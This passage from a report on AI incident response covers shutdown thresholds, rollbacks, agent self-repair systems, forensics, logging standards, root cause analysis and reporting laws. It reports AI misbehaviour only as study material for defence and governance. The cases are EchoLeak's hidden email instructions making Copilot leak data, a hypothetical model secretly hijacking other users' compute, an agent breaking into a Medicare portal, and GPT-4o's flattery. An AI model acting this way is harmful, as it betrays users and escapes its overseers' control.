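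O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild corrections, such as filtering an output, and a high one for shutdown, because false alarms are common and shutdowns are expensive. This is sensible for a model with millions of users and many kinds of fault, but less so for the dosing assistant, because a wrong dose can kill and the hospital can manage without the assistant for a night. Thresholds should probably depend on how bad the next failure could be and how good the fallback is. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a later report from the same group, adds that developers need continuous logging and monitoring to support these corrections.

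Developers had withdrawn AI models before the practice had a name. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because its messages were toxic, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced made-up facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to roll the update back on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to change the model's training and standing instructions and to add more guardrails.

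Companies still sometimes remove new AI features within days of launch, as Stan (2026) describes in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*. They can also hold a model back before release, which is much easier than a recall because no customers rely on it yet. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Milder corrections, such as a new output filter, are harder for outsiders to see, so full withdrawals are probably overrepresented in the public record.

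### Copies, customers and old faults

All of these corrections require the developer to control access to the model. If it has published the weights, it can release a better version and ask websites to take the old one down, but it can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. It can't correct stolen copies either. Copies held by business partners are easier to correct, since a contract can oblige the partners to follow the developer's corrections.

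Even when a developer fully controls a model, customers' reliance on it makes it harder to switch off. Shutdown can break their products, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also suggest exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that a developer doesn't feel contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model. Contracts don't solve the problem of competition, since a company that shuts down its model first may lose customers to rivals.

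Rolling back also undoes whatever the newer version had fixed. Suppose Monday's update made the dosing assistant worse at dosing patients with weak kidneys but enabled it to recognise a dangerous combination of drugs. Restoring the old model would correct the kidney problem, but the assistant would again fail to recognise the drug combination. Older models may also be vulnerable to jailbreaks that people have discovered since their release. Before a rollback, the developer should at least review the problems the update fixed and tell customers which ones will return.

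Sometimes the older model isn't safe enough to restore. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The developer shuts the model down and doesn't restore an earlier version until it knows whether that version could do the same.

### Agents that respond to their own incidents

An agent can do a lot of damage before a person has read the alert. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built a system that handles incidents inside the agent's own cycle of planning and acting. A person writes rules in plain language, each with a tool that triggers it, a condition to check and a repair. The system then works as follows:

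1. The agent uses a tool, for example to run some code.
2. The software finds the rules for that tool, and the agent inspects its surroundings to see whether any of their conditions holds. One condition is that someone has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder.
3. If it holds, the agent carries out the repair. Here it deletes the copy and checks for other exposed files.
4. The agent abandons its original task.
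5. It derives a new rule from what happened, such as a ban on plans to copy files from system folders into user folders.
6. In later tasks, the software checks every plan against the derived rules and blocks a matching action before the agent takes it.

The researchers tested this on three kinds of agent running on GPT-5: one that writes code, one that does household tasks in a simulator and one that uses a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks, many of which caused no incident because the agent refused or couldn't complete them.

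| | Coding | Household | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks that led to an incident | 567 of 750 | 143 of 250 | 47 of 210 |
| Incidents detected | 542 | 143 | 44 |
| Incidents contained and repaired | 122 of 122 scored | 134 | 43 |
| Incidents that a new rule kept from recurring | 535 | 138 | 43 |
| Average time to check | 6.9 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| Average time to contain and repair | 10.5 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 25.9 seconds |
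| Run time on safe tasks, compared with no system | Not reported | 1.44 times | 1.40 times |

The repair figure for coding looks perfect because Xiao and colleagues excluded 18 of the 25 risk categories as irreversible. The excluded categories account for 445 of the 567 incidents and include deleting sensitive files and posting them online. The system checks for an incident only after the agent has acted, so for most coding incidents it could only try to prevent a recurrence.

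When the agent had to work out its own repairs instead of using written ones, the success rate fell from 92% to 81% for household tasks and from 98% to 77% for browser tasks, and responses took about 30% longer. This is good evidence for writing containment steps in advance, and human responders would probably benefit too.

The derived rules also seemed to work well. The researchers ran 100 coding tasks three times, and the number of incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0. For 100 household tasks, it fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. But each round repeated the same tasks, so the result is only weak evidence of how the rules would handle unfamiliar ones. The researchers also wrote their main rules by hand from the tests' descriptions of the risks, an advantage that a company facing a new kind of incident wouldn't have. When GPT-5 wrote the rules from examples, detection ranged from 85%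 to 96%, and some of the repairs were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

A more basic weakness is that the agent that caused the incident also decides whether one occurred and repairs it. This may be acceptable for careless mistakes, but it is a poor safeguard if an attacker has taken control of the agent, or if the agent is deliberately exceeding its instructions, which is a separate problem with its own guidance.

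### Safe states, with and without a broken part

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Both rely on mechanisms that detect a fault and put the machine into a safe state. ISO 26262 adds a time limit. Engineers estimate how soon a fault could cause an accident, and the car has to detect the fault and respond within that time.

Calculating whether a check can finish before harm occurs would be useful for AI. A doctor may prescribe a blood thinner hours before a nurse gives it, so a pharmacist can check the prescription in time. An agent that posts a confidential file online causes harm within about a second, so a seven-second check that starts after the action is too late. The agent needs permission before taking such actions.

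A safe state helps only if something switches the system into it, and a conventional fault detector can't do this for the dosing assistant because no part is broken. ISO 21448 is the standard for errors in how a car perceives the road when every part is working. Engineers using it look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that lead to these errors, such as low sun that blinds a camera. They can then improve the system, restrict where it may operate or hand control back to the driver.

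For the dosing assistant, the triggering condition is a patient with weak kidneys. Once the hospital knows this, it can have the assistant withhold its recommendation for such patients and keep using it for the others. This restriction is much less disruptive than a shutdown, but someone has to find the condition first and also check that there isn't another one.

### Grounding a fleet and correcting a pacemaker

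Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of a type, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. The US regulator allowed it to fly again only in November 2020, after Boeing changed the flight-control software and the regulator approved new pilot training. Regulators can also ground part of a fleet. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, the US regulator grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, and airlines brought them back one at a time after inspection.

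A developer can withdraw a hosted model much faster than airlines can ground a fleet. Airlines can inspect aircraft one at a time for faults such as loose bolts, which only some of them may have, but inspecting copies of a model this way wouldn't help because they all have the same weights. A company that has built its product on one model may also have no replacement ready, whereas passengers can take another plane.

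Recalls of medical devices offer a better comparison for systems that people can't do without. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a device where it is. In 2017 the manufacturer Abbott had to fix a security flaw in about 465,000 pacemakers, and removing them would have been far more dangerous than leaving them in. Patients instead went to a clinic for a software update that took about three minutes. During the update, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that paced the heart at 67 beats per minute. The regulator published the known risks of the update, including a 0.003% chance that the device would stop working completely.

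That backup mode is a good model for an AI assistant that people rely on. Switching off a factory press makes it safe, but switching off a chatbot may not be safe for someone in distress who talks to it every night. Responders choosing an assistant's safe state therefore have to consider what its users will do next. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and some users protested as if they had lost a friend. The company brought the model back for paying customers within days.

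CoSAI recommends standard fallback modes but leaves organisations to define them. The dosing assistant could show an up-to-date chart with no recommendation. An agent that makes payments could finish or reverse the current transaction, then keep only read access. A fallback for a companion chatbot is harder to define, but a reasonable choice might be a simpler, thoroughly tested version, with an honest notice about the change and a quick route to human help. The company would have to keep that version running and tested all year, and it should expect the change to upset some users anyway.

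### How many clean trials are enough

After the developer repairs the model, one correct dose is only weak evidence that the repair worked, because the model's answers vary. If the repaired model still fails in 2% of cases, a single test has a 98% chance of missing the failure, and even 50 tests have a 36% chance of missing it.

The number of tests needed follows from a short calculation. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

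(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

So after n trials without a failure, a team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time to check by hand, at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 hours |

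Xiao and colleagues report no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks, but a sample this small is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

The trials have to resemble the cases that matter. If the hospital runs one patient's details 3,000 times, it learns only about that patient. If it draws 3,000 patients at random and 5% have weak kidneys, it has tested only 150 at-risk patients, and the bound on their failure rate is 2%. The team also can't keep adjusting the model until it passes the same 3,000 cases, because the adjustments may fix only those cases. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 4,700 trials.

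Testing alone can't show that very rare failures are rare enough. The strictest level in IEC 61508 for systems in continuous use allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years. Safety engineers rely instead on simple designs, independent backups and known failure rates for parts. Little of this evidence is available for a language model, so protection against the worst outcomes has to come mainly from something outside the model, such as a fixed upper limit on the dose in a medical system.

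CoSAI recommends restoring service in phases, with agreed criteria, approvals and closer monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues want outside auditors or testers to help check the repair, and would set an extremely high bar for returning a model to service if it is known to be capable of causing a catastrophe. They cite the COVID-19 vaccine trials, in which a safety board investigated after a participant fell ill and could recommend restarting the trial, keeping it stopped or resuming it slowly with more tests. Regulators then reviewed the recommendation.

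A phased return also provides more trials. The operator of a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day could send 1% of them to the repaired model and collect 300,000 trials in three days. But the 3/n rule holds only if every failure is noticed. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Those users are also exposed to any remaining faults, which may be acceptable if the faults cause excessive flattery but not if they cause overdoses.

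The hospitals could test the repaired dosing assistant without that risk by having doctors use the printed chart while the assistant made recommendations that nobody followed. Pharmacists would compare its recommendations with the doses from the chart. If the 40 hospitals together saw 200 patients with weak kidneys a day, they would have 3,000 comparisons after 15 days. If the developer changed the model again on the tenth day, the hospitals would have to start over.

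## Preserving evidence and finding the cause

Restoring last week's model should stop the wrong doses, but it may also remove the best evidence of why they happened, because nobody can test the faulty version unless someone has kept a copy.

### What to copy, and when

Digital forensics is the collection and study of evidence from computers. After the ransomware attack, an examiner would copy the servers' disks bit by bit, gather the logs, and save the contents of the servers' working memory, which are lost when the power goes off. She would also compute a hash of each copy, which is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data, and record everyone who handled the copy. A court or an insurer can use this record, called the chain of custody, to check that the evidence is genuine.

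An AI case needs some further evidence, and several companies may hold it. CoSAI asks for the system prompt (the standing instructions), the user's prompts, the settings and the raw output, along with logs from every outside tool. For the dosing assistant, the list might look like this:

| Evidence | Likely holder | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and its past versions | Manufacturer | Whether the manufacturer also changed its instructions that week |
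| Full request and raw answer | Manufacturer | Whether the kidney result reached the model |
| Model version and settings | Developer | Which model gave the dose |
| Retrieved documents | Manufacturer | Whether the model read an outdated guideline |
| Tool calls and replies | Manufacturer, hospital laboratory | Whether the laboratory returned the right patient's result |
| Stored memory | Manufacturer | Whether an earlier case influenced this one |
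| Weights of the faulty version | Developer | Whether the fault recurs in controlled tests |

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, because several of its containment measures destroy evidence. Resetting an agent's memory removes any instructions an attacker planted there, and deleting the conversation history removes the record of how they got in.

The hospital has to block the assistant's dose recommendations immediately, but it can do this without deleting anything. The manufacturer then copies the records before anyone cleans or replaces a component. For an agent on a rented server, pausing the machine is usually better than shutting it down, because a pause preserves the working memory.

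Investigators increasingly use AI to search logs. Attackers can target these tools just as they can target the models that monitor live conversations, so CoSAI suggests running the tools in an isolated environment.

### Why the wrong dose may not come back

An engineer investigating an ordinary software fault tries to reproduce it. This often fails with a language model, because the model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates. Setting the temperature to zero makes it take the most likely word every time, but the answers can still differ because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference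 can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then change too.

An investigator would need about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs 2% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for testing a repair. Seeing it would show only that the model can make this mistake, and the error on Wednesday might still have come from a mistyped kidney result. To find out what happened, she needs the saved request and answer.

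### An unfinished logging standard

International standards bodies are working on a common approach to what AI systems should record. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of standard 24970 on AI system logging, sorts the events that trigger a log entry into three groups: normal operation (such as user requests, their outcomes and software errors), automated monitoring (such as signs of attack or drift), and human oversight. Because the outcome of a request triggers an entry, a system that followed the draft would probably have recorded the wrong dose even though no alarm went off. The draft also sets requirements for third-party access, which an outside investigator would need.

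The drafters acknowledge that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use, and that logging can slow the system down. A company could therefore follow the standard and still lack a record that an investigator wants.

National standards bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that by June it had reached the final-draft stage, the last before publication. The German standards institute, DIN, still lists the German version as a project in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), so the standard appears to be unpublished.

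A European companion, EN 18229-1, is at an earlier stage. According to the German engineering association VDE, its topics include logging for monitoring after sale and special provisions for remote biometric identification. The standard is meant to support Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. If the EU formally adopts it, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to comply.

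### Keeping prompts or deleting them

Investigators want companies to keep complete conversations for a long time, but users have good reasons to want them deleted, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and debts. In May 2025, a US judge hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the obligation ended that September.

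Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the relevant law lags behind the technology. Removing names may not help much, since a conversation about a rare disease in a small town can identify the patient.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, suggest storing complete logs for a limited default period and extending it when an incident needs investigation. They suggest a longer default period for agents that can spend a user's money or give financial advice. At the time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to store nothing by default for some approved customers, and Ezell and colleagues suggest being strict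 about who qualifies.

Keeping records for 30 days is not long enough to investigate harms that emerge slowly. In the earlier example, the extra bleeds showed up only in a month of combined figures from the 40 hospitals. By then, a company with a 30-day limit would already be deleting its records of the first wrong doses.

One compromise is to keep some records longer than others. Model versions, settings and times reveal little about users, so a company could keep them for years. It could encrypt the text of conversations and delete it sooner, but stop deletion as soon as anyone declares an incident. The conflict is mild for the dosing assistant because hospitals already have to keep medical records for years. It is much harder to resolve for a general chatbot, where the most harmful conversations are often the most private.

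### Three explanations of one crash

Even with complete records, investigators can reach different conclusions depending on how they look for causes. A well-documented robotaxi crash illustrates three methods.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise commissioned an inquiry from a law firm, and engineers at the consultancy Exponent wrote a separate technical analysis.

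**Root cause analysis** works backwards from the harm. In its simplest version, the "five whys", a team keeps asking why until it reaches something it can fix:

1. Why did the car drag the woman? It pulled over while she was underneath.
2. Why did it pull over? It had classified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed it to pull over after one.
3. Why did it misclassify the collision? It had lost accurate track of where she was.
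4. Why did it lose track of her? Its software failed to recognise a person in that position, though a camera could see her legs.

This is quick and suggests an obvious remedy. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to such collisions.

However, the five whys tend to produce a single chain of causes, and the team decides where it ends. A software engineering blog, tianpan.co (2026), argues that the method fits AI badly because it assumes one deterministic cause. Its example is an airline chatbot that misled a customer about a refund while every technical measure looked normal. *Hazardous States and Accidents* objects more broadly that an accident requires both a hazardous system and unfavourable conditions. By that reasoning, Cruise's whole fleet was in a hazardous state before 2 October, and the other driver created the unfavourable conditions.

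**Fault trees** can show several causes at once. A fault tree, as *Risk Structures* (2019) describes it, connects an undesired "top event" to basic events through logical gates. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, and an OR gate needs only one. A simplified tree for the crash has one AND gate with four inputs:

- A person is under the car after a collision, because another vehicle threw them there OR because the robotaxi knocked them down.
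- The car classifies the collision as a side impact.
- Its rules tell it to pull over after a side impact.
- No other check detects the person before the car moves.

Preventing any one of the four would have prevented the dragging. Engineers can also use the tree to calculate risk. Suppose the car misclassifies 1 in 10 such collisions, and its check for people underneath misses 1 in 10. If the two failures are independent, both happen in 1 collision in 100. But if both functions rely on the same perception software, a single error can make both fail, and this could happen in as many as 1 collision in 10. A useful backup would therefore rely on something else, such as a sensor under the car.

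Fault trees have the same limit as failure mode analysis when applied to the inside of a language model. A tree for the dosing assistant would show "the model ignored the kidney result" as a single box with no causes beneath it.

*Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (Mylius, 2024) proposed applying causal analysis to many incidents at once by having language models read incident reports and infer possible causes. This could reveal patterns that no single case shows, but the inferences depend on what the reports contain. According to *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents, so its taxonomy labels technical causes as either known or potential. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) later used a language model to sort reports by type of risk and severity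 of harm, which are easier to judge from news stories than causes are.

**CAST**, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. It treats an accident as a failure of control, where control includes management and regulation as well as machinery. Investigators establish the facts and identify the hazard, then draw a diagram of who controls what and the feedback each controller receives. For each controller, they ask why its action made sense given the information it had. They then look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as commercial pressure, and recommend changes.

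| Controller | What happened | What a CAST investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Pulled over after the collision | What information would have revealed the person underneath? |
| Cruise's engineers | Made pulling over the response to a side impact | Why did they think moving was safer than staying put? |
| Cruise's managers | Kept the fleet running after the crash | Who could ground it, and what did they know? |
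| California's regulators | Met Cruise staff who didn't point out the dragging; suspended its permits three weeks later | Could they have obtained the video and data directly? |

The last two rows don't appear in the five whys. They matter because Cruise didn't consider the dragging serious enough to fix the cars, according to the motoring site The Autopian, and a better side-impact classifier would not correct that judgement.

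CAST also suits AI because it can be used when no part of the system has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which uses a related method to look for hazards in advance, notes that every AI in a system can work exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to harm. The approach can also cover attacks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) avoids the word "accident" to include deliberate misuse.

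CAST's main drawbacks are that it takes a lot of time, requires access to managers, and can produce a long list of contributing factors without showing which matter most. It seems worth the effort for a serious injury or a near miss that put many people at risk. For an hour-long chatbot outage, the five whys are probably enough.

### Why an agent went wrong

Agents make causes harder to trace, since an error may begin in the model, a web page or a tool and cause harm many steps later. Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups:

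| Group | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok made it bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A usage limit keeps a customer-service agent from seeing a customer's orders, so it gives generic advice |
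| Cognitive errors | Failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or carrying out an action | A coding agent builds its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available |

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the last step before the harm. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive" describes visible flaws in an agent's behavior and doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

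The paper applies the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data without the user doing anything. The system factor was that Copilot's filters missed both the incoming instructions and the outgoing data. The contextual factor was that Copilot had access to an inbox that anyone could email.

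The cognitive error is less clear. The model may have misclassified the hidden command as a user's request, or it may have identified the command as malicious and followed it anyway. Training the model to recognise planted commands would help only in the first case. Outsiders can't tell from public information which happened, so they also can't judge how well Microsoft's repair addresses the error.

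Ezell and colleagues therefore specify what an incident report should contain and what companies should keep in case an investigator asks:

| Records | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts, with sensitive details removed | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, the model's written reasoning, times and session identifiers |
| System | Exact version, public documentation, settings such as temperature | Training methods and data, change logs, test results, access to the same version for reruns |
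| Tools | Name, version, what the tool lets the agent do | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

Investigators can easily overlook the state of the tool an agent was using. If an agent buys the wrong item, its log may show a click on "pay" but not what was already in the shopping basket. The model's written reasoning can also mislead investigators because, as Ezell and colleagues note, it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

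A bigger gap in Ezell and colleagues' framework is that it leaves out management. It draws on an aviation scheme whose top level is the organisation's influence on an accident, but none of its own three groups covers the organisation. An investigator who used only this framework on the Cruise crash could miss the decision to keep the fleet running. Sidhu and colleagues fill part of this gap by asking companies to preserve records of design changes, accepted risks and who approved what.

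### How the NTSB works with Boeing and Tesla

Cruise chose and paid its own investigators, including a law firm whose report dealt largely with what the company had told regulators. In aviation, Annex 13 makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it and requires the investigation to be independent. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives.

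The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has only about 400 staff, so it depends on the companies involved for technical knowledge. It does this through what it calls the party system:

1. The NTSB appoints an investigator in charge and invites organisations that can contribute expertise, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to become parties. The aviation regulator is a party by law.
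2. The parties send technical staff. The NTSB bars lawyers and insurers.
3. NTSB specialists lead groups on subjects such as engines or crew performance. Party members help to collect and check the facts.
4. The parties leave before the analysis. They may submit their own proposed findings, but NTSB staff write the report.
5. The board members vote on the probable cause and make recommendations, which are not binding.

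Parties to an NTSB investigation must not publish information from it without permission. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in California because the company had released details. Tesla said it had withdrawn, and the investigation continued without the company.

The party system gives investigators access to the engineers who know the product best, but those engineers work for the company with the most to lose. Researchers at RAND warned in 2000 that the system was vulnerable to conflicts of interest. Keeping the parties out of the analysis reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a manufacturer can still influence which facts investigators look at.

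Unlike the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), regulators investigate to enforce rules. In September 2026 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercabs the day after their debut, partly over compliance with federal standards, according to the OECD's *US Regulators Probe Tesla's AI-Driven Cybercabs After Launch* (2026). A regulator can order a recall, which the NTSB can't, but a company that may face penalties has good reason to volunteer as little information as possible.

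### Why hospitals keep recommending more training

Hospitals have used root cause analysis since the 1990s, but the recommendations it produces are often weak. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 hospital reviews in the Australian state of Victoria, rating 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. A strong remedy, such as a connector that doesn't fit the wrong tube, makes the error difficult or impossible. A weak one, such as a training course or a new policy, depends on people remembering something.

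Kellogg and colleagues (2017) found much the same in 302 reviews from a US academic hospital. The most common solutions were training, process changes and reminders of existing policy, and several types of event kept happening despite repeated reviews. Weak remedies are cheap enough that a review team can usually order them without asking for money, whereas strong ones often need a budget or a supplier's cooperation.

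AI companies face the same temptation. After the wrong doses, the hospital could remind doctors to check every recommendation, and the manufacturer could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to consider kidney function. Both remedies are weak, because the doctor may forget and the model may not follow the instruction. A strong remedy would be ordinary software that blocks any dose above the limit for the patient's kidney function, whatever the model recommends.

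### Reviews without blame

Software companies adopted the blameless post-mortem partly from aviation and medicine. After an outage, the engineers involved write down what they saw, what they believed at the time and why their actions seemed reasonable. Managers promise not to punish honest mistakes. If an engineer deleted the wrong database, reviewers ask why one command could delete it and why the two databases had similar names. CoSAI recommends holding this review within one to two weeks of resolving an AI incident and assigning each improvement an owner.

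The software reliability blog Surfing Complexity points out that holding one person accountable for the follow-up encourages reviewers to name a single faulty component, because a component has an owner. Many failures come from interactions between components, which often nobody owns. The fault in the dosing case could well lie in the interaction between the developer's update and the manufacturer's instructions, which belong to different companies.

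Blameless reviews work well for learning inside a company, but they let the company decide what the public hears. Engineers may also hesitate to conclude that their executives launched a product too early, even if nobody would punish the engineers for a mistake in the code.

### Should AI have its own investigator?

The argument for an independent body depends on who holds the evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases cover many companies but lack logs, while developers have the logs but little incentive to share what they find. A government can require disclosure and compare cases across companies. At NIST's May 2026 workshop, Turri's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggested a mandatory repository under federal oversight, with first-hand reports that someone could then investigate.

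Access to evidence is the most obvious difficulty. Aviation investigators can recover a flight recorder from the wreckage, but the evidence from an AI incident sits on a company's servers, and the company could delete it. Investigators would need legal power to demand records and forbid deletion. Giving them a copy of the model's weights would create another target for thieves, but Ezell and colleagues suggest that they could work at the developer's premises or through a special connection. They cite the UK and US government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Access to the weights may not explain much anyway, because anyone examining them can learn little about why a model gave a particular answer. Logs, change records and the ability to rerun the same version would probably be more useful.

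Expertise is scarce, and AI companies pay far more than governments. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may lack the skills for in-depth investigations. A party system would help, but an investigator that depended on one developer's engineers would struggle to check their claims. Inviting the deployer and outside researchers as parties would provide some balance. The NTSB has shown that generalists can investigate AI successfully. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the NTSB found that the software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also criticised Uber's safety management and the inattentive safety driver.

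Investigating every AI incident would overwhelm any agency. The NTSB faces the same problem on US roads, where about 40,000 people die each year, so it investigates only a small number of crashes that may teach something new. An AI investigator could similarly choose incidents that affect many deployers or reveal a new kind of failure. It would probably leave ordinary chatbot errors to the companies involved.

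Aircraft makers have trade secrets, as AI developers do, and the NTSB examines their confidential designs and publishes what it needs to explain the accident. US law also bars it from releasing cockpit voice recordings, so it publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. Investigators of AI incidents could likewise publish only the relevant parts of users' conversations. Developers have a stronger objection to publication than trade secrecy when an explanation would show attackers how to repeat the incident. Security researchers usually delay publication until a fix is available, but some weaknesses in language models have no complete fix.

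Another objection is that AI is a component of many industries, not an industry itself. An investigator who understood language models but not hospitals might miss why the nurses trusted the dosing assistant. This is a good reason to let existing transport and health investigators lead in their own fields, with help from a small AI team. But no existing investigator covers general chatbots or agents on the open internet. Most inquiries into the agent incidents of 2026 have come from the organisations that ran the agents and from regulators.

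No government appears to have created an independent body specifically to investigate AI incidents. The Dutch Safety Board can investigate across many sectors, and in 2021 it published a report on security flaws in Citrix software, so it could presumably take on an AI case. The closest US precedent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 under an executive order. Its members came from government and industry, and it had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. Congress could make an AI investigator harder to abolish by creating it by statute, as it did with the National Transportation Safety Board.

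## Legal duties to report, and their deadlines

Without an independent investigator, governments learn about most AI incidents from the companies involved, which often decide for themselves what to report and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a case in which an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report such an event.

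Laws requiring AI incident reporting are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made it compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

### AI laws beside security and safety laws

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider", the company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name. The provider is the developer in the case of a language model and the manufacturer in the case of the dosing assistant.

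| Law | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
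| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | AI Office | Serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, in use |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
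| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | State agency | As in California | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisation that controls the data | Data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | In force |
| NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive | Organisations in sectors such as energy and health | National cyber response team or authority | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | In force through national laws |
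| DORA | Banks and other financial firms | Financial supervisor | Major computer-related incident | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, at most 24 after it becomes aware; two later reports | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | National cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Actively exploited flaw or severe security incident | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report later | Reporting in force since September 2026 |
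| CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | Operators of critical infrastructure | CISA | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom | No duty until CISA's final rule takes effect |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | National device authority | Serious incident; safety correction | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health; 2 for a public health threat | In force |
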